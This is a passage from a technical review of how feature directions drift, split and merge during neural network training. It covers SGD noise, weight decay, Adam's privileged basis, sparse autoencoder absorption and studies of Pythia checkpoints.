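$$(WQ^{\top})(QU)x = WUx,$$

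so the hidden layer can turn without any effect on the output, just as a residual stream can. With two inputs and two hidden units, one solution represents input A along (1, 0) and input B along (0, 1). Another represents A along (0, 1) and B along (−1, 0), and its output layer undoes the quarter turn. Every angle in between works equally well, so the solutions form a ring.

The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random sample of the data, here a single example, so the updates are noisy. If an update pushes the network off the ring, the average loss rises and later updates pull the network back. Movement along the ring doesn't change the average loss, so nothing reverses this movement and it accumulates.

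This drift is slow because an update has no component along the ring unless earlier noise has already pushed the network off it. For $n$ independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, the drift rate is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}\,(n-1)(n+2),$$

where $D$ is half the mean squared angle, in radians, by which a representation turns per step. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay this network could fit every example exactly, and the noise would vanish.

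Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's simulations matched the theory closely, but the predicted drift can be tiny. In one setting they simulated, with ten inputs, $\eta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, the formula gives a typical turn of about 0.05 degrees over 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training. In another, with three inputs and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both 0.1, it gives about 8 degrees. Neither number applies to a transformer, which has many layers, nonlinear steps and a different optimizer.

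Two of the theory's predictions are easier to carry over. The first is that representations rotate rigidly together, with fluctuations in the angles between them averaging out. Noise of this kind would produce shared rotation and very little lasting drift in individual features. The second is that the representation of a frequent input turns more slowly than the others, as the representations of familiar odours do, so features that fire often should drift less.

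A follow-up paper, *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), traced some of the noise to parts of the data that the network learns to ignore. An example that mixes relevant and irrelevant parts still triggers an update, even though the irrelevant part never reaches the output. Drift was faster when the ignored part had more variance or occupied more dimensions. In a test on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 dimensions, drift first sped up and then slowed as the hidden layer was made larger. It stopped when the layer had room for all 20 dimensions, because nothing was left to ignore. A language model has to ignore a lot of detail in its training text, so its training may have a lot of this noise.

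### Random walks and steady motion

Small movements add up to a much larger turn when they point the same way. After 100,000 random steps of 0.01 degrees, a direction has typically turned by $0.01 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 3$ degrees. If every step pointed the same way, it would have turned by 1,000 degrees. If only 1 percent of each step were consistent and the rest were random, the consistent part would still add up to 10 degrees, about three times the random part.

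The rotation that McCann fitted between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70M corresponds to about 44 degrees. A random walk would need to move about 0.12 degrees per training step to cover that angle, while steady motion would need only 0.0003 degrees. Comparing the angles covered over intervals of different lengths can distinguish the two. At a constant learning rate, an interval four times as long doubles the angle for a random walk and quadruples it for steady motion, if the angles stay small.

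In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), Yongzhong Xu looked for steady motion in the weights of a 51-million-parameter transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In each of the model's eight blocks, one direction captured 78 to 81 percent of the squared displacement from the starting weights, summed over checkpoints. Xu concludes that the trajectory is overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

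But a random walk would produce almost the same figure. In a space with many dimensions, the leading direction of a random walk with equal steps captures $8/\pi^2$, or 81 percent, of the squared displacement from the start. Motion along a fixed line would give nearly 100 percent. Yongzhong Xu has some evidence against a pure random walk: the main directions of movement before and after step 4,000 had an absolute cosine of 0.32, far above chance for 25 million weights. Around step 5,100, however, the updates reversed sign along the overall direction, partly undoing the earlier movement. Xu had also changed the training objective at step 4,000 by doubling the weight of a side task. The experiment therefore does not establish how much of the motion is steady, and it provides no direct evidence about features.

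### Uneven valleys and weight decay

Solutions with equal loss can differ in other ways, and then noise can push a network steadily in one direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with the loss $L = (xy)^2$. It is zero everywhere on the line $y = 0$, which forms the floor of a valley that widens towards $x = 0$. Suppose that noise has moved the weights from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1). The next gradient step is

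$$-\eta\,(2xy^2,\; 2x^2y) = -\eta\,(0.2,\; 20).$$

Most of this step returns the weights to the valley floor, but a small part reduces $x$. If noise pushes them to (10, −0.1) instead, the return movement reverses direction, but $x$ still falls by the same amount. Random noise across the valley therefore moves the weights steadily along it, towards its wider part. Researchers call this implicit regularization because it selects among solutions without an explicit penalty.

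Ratzon and colleagues trained small networks to predict what an agent sees next as it walks along a corridor. The loss soon levelled off, but over a much longer period fewer and fewer hidden units remained active, and the units still active carried more information about the agent's position. Nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, across several tasks and learning rules, showed fast learning followed by slow directed movement. Ratzon and colleagues expect an undirected random walk once the directed movement ends.

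Four datasets of hippocampal recordings from mice and rats show the same pattern. The number or share of active cells fell, while the remaining cells became more informative. Many earlier experiments may have missed this phase because the animals already knew their surroundings well.

The directed phase can outlast a training run. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), SGD needs on the order of $1/\eta$ steps to reach the valley floor and $1/\eta^2$ steps to move along it. Ignoring constants, a learning rate of 0.001 means a thousand steps to reach the floor and a million to move along it.

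Weight decay can also cause steady motion. If a network multiplies two weights and fits the data when their product is 1, then (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) fit equally well. The sum of squares is about 16 for (4, 0.25) and only 2 for (1, 1), so weight decay pulls the weights towards (1, 1). *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that SGD's own noise also brings the two weights to equal size. Artificial noise added to ordinary gradient descent makes them wander at random instead. The type of noise therefore matters as well as the amount, so models of drift that add noise by hand may not match real training.

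Such rebalancing can turn a feature. If a feature has the direction (1, 1) and the first coordinate doubles while later weights compensate, its direction becomes (2, 1), a turn of about 18 degrees. But rotating the whole space leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so weight decay by itself should change the angles between features more than it turns them all together.

### Crowding by new features

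A network that learns a new feature has to fit it into its existing dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store more features than they had dimensions, the feature directions often formed regular shapes. In two dimensions, three equally important features are 120 degrees apart, while four form two pairs of opposite directions.

Suppose that features A, B and C point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees when the network learns a feature D. In the nearest arrangement with two opposed pairs, A stays at 0 degrees, B moves to 90, C moves to 270, and D points at 180. B and C each turn 30 degrees in opposite directions, so the best shared rotation for the three old features is zero and all of the movement is individual drift.

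The features can keep their meanings throughout, because each one still fires only on its own inputs. At 120 degrees, an active feature of strength 1 gives each of the other two a false reading of −0.5, which a ReLU replaces with zero. In the new arrangement the false readings are 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs zero for both.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the arrangement depends on the training objective and on which features occur together. Correlated features, for example, can form clusters instead of spreading out. A new feature also needs less of the available space in 1,024 dimensions than in two, although a large model learns many thousands of features.

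If crowding contributes to drift, old features should move away from new ones that interfere with them, and should move most when many new features appear. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, so crowding should cause more movement in the next few thousand steps than late in training. Their crosscoders could be used to test this because they contain both when features appear and the directions of the features already present, but no published study appears to have done so.

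### Layers that read the features

A direction is useful only if later weights read from it. At the last layer, the score for token $v$ is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and that token's row $w_v$ in the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Read Out* points out that this score can change between checkpoints because the hidden state moved, the row moved, or both did. Each training example pulls the correct token's row towards the hidden state and the hidden state towards that row, so when one moves, the gradient tends to make the other follow.

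*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* uses a simulation to show why hidden and output weights have to stay matched. While the whole network kept learning, the hidden weights could drift without harm because the output weights continually adjusted. When the output weights were fixed and the hidden weights drifted at random, performance fell sharply.

McCann has some evidence that a fixed output matrix holds certain directions in place. He trained four new copies of his bracket-matching transformer with the original's trained input and output matrices frozen. He then tried to control the copies by adding vectors from the original to their activations. A vector that shifts the network's count of open brackets worked as well in the copies as in the original, but a vector for closing brackets did not transfer properly. The rotation between the copies was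 still nearly as large as a random one, so the frozen matrices seem to have held only a few directions in place. The copies came from separate training runs, but the same may apply to checkpoints from one run.

If features follow their readers, freezing the unembedding matrix partway through training should reduce drift, especially in late layers. Changing how fast the matrix learns should change when the drift happens. In 31-million-parameter models, He and colleagues have already tried the second intervention. They trained the unembedding matrix at 0.25, 1 and 4 times the usual learning rate, and its features typically peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively. They did not track feature directions in earlier layers, so it's unknown whether the timing of drift there changed too.

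### Adam's preferred coordinates

Rotating a network's weights before training with SGD rotates the whole path of training with them. This is not true of Adam, because it divides each coordinate of an update by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the signs, so a gradient of (3, 1) becomes a step along (1, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the gradient. If the coordinate axes turn so that the same gradient is (3.16, 0), Adam moves straight along it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* explains that this happens because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it.

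In that paper, Devender Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had rotated weights inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent. Under ordinary gradient descent, they stayed together except for rounding errors.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested Adam's effect on the residual stream by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. They measured excess kurtosis, which is near zero when no coordinate is special and high when a few coordinates have extreme values. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* had concluded by ruling out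 layer normalization and limited numerical precision.

Adam could therefore cause a steady rotation of the whole space, which weight decay alone can't do. The rising kurtosis could mean that features are gradually moving towards the coordinate axes, or that a few coordinates are growing larger while most feature directions stay the same. Measuring the kurtosis of decoder columns, scaled to length 1, at each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities. Adam also complicates the noise theory, because in the simulations of Ratzon and colleagues, networks without added noise kept changing under Adam but stopped changing under ordinary gradient descent.

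### The learning-rate confound

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate after a short warmup, so directions may slow down late in training merely because the updates are smaller. If the learning rate falls to a tenth, steady motion becomes about ten times slower. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula, the same reduction lowers the drift rate $D$ by a factor of 1,000 and the angle covered in a given number of steps by a factor of about 32. The late levelling-off that Xu and colleagues observed could therefore occur even if no direction had reached a stable position.

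Weight decay adds to the problem. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, studied how fast the weight vector of a single neuron turns. Updates lengthen the vector and weight decay shortens it, until the two effects balance. With AdamW, the vector then turns at each step by an expected angle, in radians, of

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $\beta_1$ sets how long Adam averages past gradients. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, that is 0.19 degrees per step, and at a tenth of the learning rate it is 0.06 degrees. Kosson and colleagues derived the formula for updates that consist entirely of noise, so a weight vector can turn at a steady rate without learning anything. Feature directions depend on many such vectors and need not turn at the same rate.

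Researchers can partly check for this confound with existing checkpoints by plotting movement against the sum of the learning rates up to each step, instead of against the step number. A steadily moving direction that slows only because of the schedule should then give a straight line, while one that is settling should still level off. A random walk needs a different scale, so researchers must know the type of motion before they can use this check. A more direct test would be to continue training from a late checkpoint at a higher learning rate and see whether the features start moving again.

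### Separating the causes with branched runs

The most informative experiment would start several training runs from one checkpoint. In the simplest version, the branches differ only in the order of the data. Suppose that a feature's displacement in each branch is a shared part $s$ plus an independent random part $r$. The cosine between the displacements in two branches is then approximately

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2},$$

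which is the steady share of the squared movement. A cosine near 0 would indicate a random walk, and one near 1 steady motion. Each branch needs its own SAE for the starting checkpoint, trained with a different seed. Otherwise the same error in the starting direction would enter both displacements and look like steady motion. Further branches could each change one condition:

| Possible cause | Expected movement | Change in the branch |
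|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | Mostly shared rotation, different in each branch | Larger batches, which reduce the noise |
| Weight decay | Steady changes in the angles between features | No weight decay |
| Crowding | Old features move away from new ones | Data with new material, such as another language |
| Changing readers | Features follow the weights that read them | Frozen unembedding matrix |
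| Adam's coordinates | Steady movement relative to the coordinate axes | SGD, compared at equal loss |
| Learning-rate schedule | Slower movement as updates shrink | Constant learning rate |

The changes overlap somewhat. For instance, new training data also changes the output matrix, and removing weight decay changes how far each update turns the weights.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov started more than 10,000 copies of their small network from the same point and trained them on different random samples. Yongzhong Xu compared optimizers and raised the learning rate again late in training, but measured weights and task performance rather than individual feature directions. He and colleagues varied the speed of the output matrix. In a separate test, they halved the warmup, and the timing of the matrix's features did not change. No published study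 appears to have combined branched runs of a language model with measurements of individual feature directions. The causes of late drift in models such as Pythia therefore remain unknown, although noise in a rotation-symmetric network can't easily explain lasting changes in the angles between features.

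## Splitting and merging of features during training

Learning a new distinction changes the angles between features. If a network has one direction for animals and later represents birds and fish differently, its vectors for birds and fish have to move apart. Rotating the whole space can't do this. Researchers call this change splitting, but they also use the word for a change in the dictionary that can happen while the network stays unchanged.

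### Larger dictionaries and new distinctions

Bricken and colleagues (2023) described the dictionary kind of splitting, in which a larger SAE trained on the same activations often learns several specific features where a smaller one learned a single general feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mathematics feature splitting into features for algebra, geometry and so on. In one SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they found separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". To detect such cases, they train a classifier on the SAE feature that best predicts a token's first letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split if one more feature raises the classifier's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03.

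The number of features that splitting produces depends largely on the method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters using transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder features that ever fired grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A large enough dictionary could give every data point its own feature. Their own method, which decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations, used between 6,500 and 7,000 components even when they varied its capacity eightfold.

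Splitting during training is a different matter, because here the network comes to represent a distinction that it lacked before. To show that a parent feature at one checkpoint has split into children at a later one, a study should meet four conditions:

- **Same dictionary settings.** The SAEs at both checkpoints have the same number of features and the same number active per input. Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs split features more often, so a fixed size isn't enough.
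- **Containment.** The children fire almost only on inputs where the parent fired at the earlier checkpoint.
- **Distinct directions.** The angle between the children exceeds what SAE seed noise would produce.
- **Distinct effects.** Removing one child changes the network's predictions in a different way from removing the other.

Suppose a parent feature fires on 1,000 tokens of a sample at step 10,000. At step 143,000, feature A fires on 500 tokens, including 480 of the parent's 1,000, and feature B fires on 450 tokens, including 430 of the parent's. Containment is then about 96 percent for both. If A and B never fire together, they cover 91 percent of the parent's old inputs, which leaves little for a third child.

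Even with fixed SAE settings, the dictionary can split a feature when the network's representation of it hasn't changed. If the network stops using some other features, the SAE can use their dictionary entries for finer versions of those that remain. Training a larger SAE on the earlier checkpoint would help to check this. If both children appear there, the network had already made the distinction. A probe trained to separate the children's inputs could also help, but it needs testing on words it hasn't seen, because even an untrained network gives each token its own vector.

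### Feature absorption

An SAE can also show what looks like a split when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with "s". If the network has one direction for "short" and another for "starts with S", an SAE should activate both features on that word. But it can lower its sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" feature off. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

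Merging two features that are active together reduces the total strength needed to reconstruct the activation. Suppose $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ are perpendicular unit vectors, each with strength 1 in the network. Two separate features reconstruct the activation with a total strength of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature with the column $(d_S + d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In a TopK SAE, the single feature also uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

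Chanin and colleagues deliberately produced absorption using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 was present. The SAE's entry for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder column for feature 1 became a mixture of both directions. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

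The "short" example comes from a real SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2. Its feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The column of feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues found that removing feature 1085 badly hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing only the part of the feature orthogonal to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

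Suppose the network represents "short" too weakly at an early checkpoint for the SAE to give it its own dictionary entry, and the "starts with S" feature fires on it as it does on other words starting with S. Later the network represents "short" more strongly, the SAE gives it an entry, and absorption begins. The new feature fires on part of the parent's earlier set, has its own direction and effects, and appears without any change to the SAE's settings. All four conditions can therefore hold even though the network still represents the first letter of "short" as it did before.

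A researcher can recognize such a case by measuring the activations directly. If the "starts with S" direction is as strong on "short" as on other S words, the parent feature is still there and only the dictionary has stopped detecting it. Comparing encoders with decoders may also help. In the calculation above, a detector for "short" alone would be at 45 degrees to its decoder column. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches but warn that they can have other causes, such as overlap between neighbouring features.

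Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature makes most of the contribution the general feature normally would.

### Why broad distinctions come first

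A well-developed theory explains how a network acquires new distinctions, but it covers a much simpler network than a transformer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. Like Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, it has a hidden layer between two layers of weights and no nonlinear step.

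A singular value decomposition of the correlations between items and properties yields a set of modes, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. One mode may separate animals from plants, and another canaries from salmon. A mode's strength $s$ reflects how much of the data it accounts for. Suppose that a canary and a salmon can both move, an oak and a rose both have roots, and each of the four also has one property of its own. The animal–plant mode is then $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as strong as the canary–salmon mode, because it also accounts for the shared properties.

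If the weights start out small, the amount $a(t)$ of a mode that the network has learned by time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Setting $a(t) = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

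With $a_0 = 0.001$, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half height after about 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5 time constants. The strong modes have almost finished growing before the weak ones visibly start. This staggering requires two layers of weights. Each layer's updates are proportional to the other layer's weights, so a mode that has grown a little grows faster. In a single-layer network, every mode reaches half height at about 0.7 time constants.

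The theory also gives the hidden vectors. Up to a rotation, item $i$ has the component $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$ along mode $\alpha$, where $v_i^\alpha$ is the item's position in that mode's pattern. Let strength 4 belong to what all four living things share, 2 to animals against plants and 1 to canary against salmon. The canary and the salmon have the same position in the first two patterns and opposite positions in the last, so the cosine between their vectors is

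$$\cos = \frac{a_1/4 + a_2/4 - a_3/2}{a_1/4 + a_2/4 + a_3/2}.$$

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Shared by all | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Cosine between canary and salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 5.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| End | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

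The two vectors start perpendicular because small random weights give each item its own direction. They become almost parallel while the network learns what the items share, then separate as it learns how they differ. The theory therefore predicts that features merge and then split, at least for items that start with unrelated directions, as a language model's tokens do.

It also predicts that when the network has learned the broad modes but not the canary–salmon mode, its output will partly attribute flight to the salmon. This error grows for a while and then disappears, even though the training data never change. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with one layer of weights never makes such errors. In a language model, a similar temporary confusion between two groups of inputs would be good evidence that a later split occurred in the network and not just in the dictionary.

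The network learns the strongest distinctions first, and breadth matters only because broad distinctions usually account for more of the data. In one of Saxe and colleagues' variants, the categories at the middle level of the hierarchy are especially unlike each other, and the network learns those first. The theory also assumes gradual learning and uncorrelated inputs, and we shouldn't expect its timing to hold for a transformer trained with Adam. However, Saxe and colleagues cite an older simulation in which a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

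### How splitting produces drift

When a parent feature splits, each child keeps the parent's direction and gains a component of its own. Suppose that the parent is (1, 0) and two equally common children gain opposite components of length 0.5. They become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Each lies 27 degrees from the parent, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.6.$$

An SAE could describe this by keeping the parent at strength 1 and adding a feature of strength 0.5 for whichever child is present, for a total of 1.5. Or it could drop the parent and use one feature per child, with strength $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. The sparsity penalty favours the second option, so the parent disappears from the dictionary, even though the network has only added a new component and the parent's direction is still present in every activation. The usual picture of splitting, in which narrow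 features replace a broad one, therefore depends partly on how SAEs work.

If that component grows gradually, as in the theory, the children keep turning for a long time. When its length is 0.2, each child is only 11 degrees from the parent. A sensitive SAE might already give each child its own feature. Each feature would then turn another 15 degrees as the component grows to 0.5, while still firing on the same inputs. This is drift in the strict sense, and removing a shared rotation doesn't eliminate it, because the children turn in opposite directions.

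Matching features by firing pattern can also make a split look like drift. Suppose child A takes over 80 percent of the parent's inputs and child B takes the rest. The parent's direction has length 1. If the children's average direction, weighted by their share of inputs, stays equal to the parent's and the children end up a distance of 1 apart, A gains a component of 0.2 perpendicular to the parent and B gains one of 0.8. A's firing pattern has a correlation of about 0.89 with the parent's, so a study that matches features this way would treat A as the same feature and report a drift of 11 degrees. It would count B, which is 39 degrees from the parent, as a new feature.

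A single split like these can't explain the near-random cosines that Stecher and colleagues measured between early and final directions, but repeated splits can move a direction further. If a feature splits $k$ times and gains a new perpendicular component of 0.5 each time, its cosine with the original direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.25k}$, which falls to 0.5 after twelve splits.

### Narrowing features in Pythia

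Stecher and colleagues provide the most detailed counts relevant to splitting. They rank each feature by how many others it contains, where one feature contains another if it fires on most of the inputs on which the other fires. A root contains at least ten other features, and a leaf contains none. They record "differentiation" when a matched feature loses contained features and ends up as a leaf. Their categories "task-general" and "abstraction" cover movement in the opposite direction, and the table adds them together as broadening. Each affected feature is counted once for every token on which it fires, and the counts are in thousands.

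| Training steps | Differentiation, 160M | Broadening, 160M | Differentiation, 410M | Broadening, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 339 | 1,000 | 431 | 1,031 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 63 | 279 | 79 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 268 | 265 | 173 | 210 |

Broadening dominates the first thousand steps and differentiation dominates the next nine thousand. After that, the two are about equal. The number of roots in Pythia-160M similarly rises from 190 at the start to 751 at step 1,000, then falls to 369 by step 10,000. One would expect this order from Saxe and colleagues' theory. However, the periods differ greatly in length, and differentiation in Pythia-160M falls from 339 per thousand steps in the first period to 17 in the second and 2 in the third.

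None of these events is a split as defined above, because Stecher and colleagues follow one feature at a time and don't examine what happened to the inputs it lost. Another feature may have taken them over, or the network may have stopped grouping them. Absorption would also count as differentiation. If "starts with S" stops firing on "short", it no longer contains the "short" feature, and its rank falls even though it hasn't changed in the network.

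Stecher and colleagues also studied the roughly 50 long-lived features in each model. They link a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad one fires on a large enough share of the narrower one's tokens, then count every feature reachable from a long-lived one through these links. In Pythia-160M, the reachable features grew from 31 percent of active features at step 1,000 to 64 percent at the end. They describe the later features as more specific sub-patterns that the long-lived ones have recruited, which sounds a lot like progressive differentiation.

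Much of this growth comes from the collapse of the last layer examined. The number of linked features rose from 987 to 1,535, but the total fell from 3,198 to 2,408. If the total had not changed, the final share would have been 48 percent. The effect is clearest between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the last layer went from 612 active features to 39. The share jumped from 45 to 62 percent over those steps, although the number of linked features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, and its share still grew from 23 to 53 percent, so the trend is probably real.

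The trend is harder to interpret. Links form chains, and containment weakens along them. If feature A fires on 60 percent of feature B's tokens and B fires on 60 percent of feature C's, A and C may have no tokens in common. Stecher and colleagues also set the required overlap separately at each checkpoint to keep the expected number of chance links low, so the criterion changes during training. Many links also connect features at different layers, whereas a split replaces a feature within one layer.

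Stecher and colleagues' own example shows how loose the links between features can be. The top feature, in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, responds to words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". The features linked beneath it include one for hashtags and function words and another for nouns such as "leader" and "partner". Stecher and colleagues judge that only three of the broad features beneath it are true specializations and that the rest are there for distributional reasons.

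They also tested whether linked features were strictly nested. For each of 916 links among the long-lived features, they compared the eight tokens that most strongly activate each feature. In 99.6 percent of the links, the two lists shared fewer than four tokens. They conclude that one feature predicts the context in which the other fires, but neither is a subtype of the other, and they offer this as a reply to Chanin and colleagues' concern about absorption.

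The test is much too strict for that conclusion. A feature for words starting with "s" completely contains the feature for "short", but its eight strongest tokens could easily all be other words, such as "sun" and "sea". Even if the top eight were drawn at random from the general feature's inputs, and the specific feature covered a tenth of those inputs, the expected overlap would be less than one token. The 99.6 percent figure is therefore compatible with a lot of real nesting.

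The test also cannot rule out absorption. When absorption is complete, the general and specific features never fire together, so no link forms between them and the pair is never tested.

In Pythia-410M, linked features have a median absolute cosine of about 0.43, more than four times the value for unlinked long-lived features in the same layers, which indicates a real relationship. But the cosine is lower than splitting or absorption would produce. A child that kept its parent's direction and gained an orthogonal component half as long would have a cosine of 0.89 with the parent, and an absorbing feature like the one above would have 0.71. Seed noise and differences between layers could account for some of the gap between these values and the measured median. Overall, though, the links seem to show which features occur together more than which features descend from others.

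### Evidence for merging

Merging is the reverse of splitting. One feature replaces several that had distinct directions at an early checkpoint, and it covers their inputs. Evidence of merging must show that the narrow features are gone, because if they remain alongside the general one, the network has learned a new feature without merging the old ones.

Xu and colleagues come closest to observing this directly. By the end of training, one of their features in Pythia-410M responds to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". Activations for the variants of such a word often start as several separate clusters and join into one during training. This fits the first half of the canary and salmon example, in which unrelated starting directions converge as the network learns what the items have in common.

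This result shows that activations converge, but it doesn't establish that features merge. Xu and colleagues chose the inputs that most strongly activate the same feature at the final checkpoint, so their activations were bound to be similar by then. A fairer test would take verb forms from a word list, without looking at any SAE, and check whether their activations converge more than those of unrelated words. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether the early SAEs had separate features for "utilize" and "utilized", or what happened to any such features. The inherited feature indices would make this easy to look up, although an index can come to refer to something else.

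Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, looked for features merging across languages. They trained SAEs on the twelfth layer of a 1.8-billion-parameter model at six checkpoints between step 10 and step 988,240. The model was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, mostly English and Japanese. Every SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of its most activating texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

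At the earliest checkpoints, most features fired on both English and Japanese text, but only because they fired on random fragments. In the middle of training, more features were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known" and one for the Japanese word for equipment. Late in training, the share of mixed-language features rose again, and these features now had meanings common to both languages. For example, one fires where a text defines a term in either language.

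The late rise in shared features is consistent with merging, and dictionary size is unlikely to explain it because the settings were fixed. But Inaba and colleagues trained the SAEs separately and didn't match features between them, so they report only proportions. They can't tell whether an English and a Japanese feature became one, or whether shared features appeared while unrelated single-language features dropped out. The choice of text also matters, because the SAEs saw only about the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, where one would expect to find definitions.

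Bayazit and colleagues describe a shift from detectors for word pieces to detectors for grammatical categories. For each feature in their crosscoders, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, separately at each checkpoint. They then labelled the ten most important features at each checkpoint by hand. For Pythia-1B, the numbers below are each feature's effect at one checkpoint as a share of its total effect over all three checkpoints, which come after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

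| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Plural nouns in technical writing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
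| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues don't trace any feature into another, so the table is only weak evidence of merging or splitting. The top rows could show a merger, since features for "-ans" and "-ists" give way to features for plural nouns in general. Later, a feature for all regular plurals fades and one for technical plurals takes its place, which could be a split. The shares also measure importance for only one grammatical task. A word-piece feature could lose its share because other features now do that task better, while still firing on the same inputs as before.

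In BLOOM, a multilingual model, at least one case counts against the claim by Bayazit and colleagues that features for single languages merge into shared ones as training proceeds. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages, including "que" and "who", is about equally important after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. The importance of a feature for the English word "that" alone is split 0.35, 0.41 and 0.24 across the same checkpoints. So the general feature was already present at the first of these checkpoints, and the English one was in use at the last. Feature overlap between languages still increased by the final checkpoint, mostly among those written in the Latin script. Most of the features Hindi shared with the others were for punctuation and parentheses.

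The crosscoders Bayazit and colleagues have already trained could be used to test for merging more directly. If two features merge, their decoder columns should point in different directions at the early checkpoint and in nearly the same direction at the late one. A split would produce the opposite change.

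## Using one dictionary or probe on several checkpoints

Researchers would like to use the same dictionary or probe on many checkpoints because a new probe needs labelled examples, a new dictionary needs a long training run, and results from a single dictionary or probe look easy to compare. But its weights stay fixed while the network's weights change, so the comparison is misleading if the features have moved. Weaker readings could mean that the network no longer represents a concept, or only that it represents the concept along a different direction.

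### What a turn does to a fixed reader

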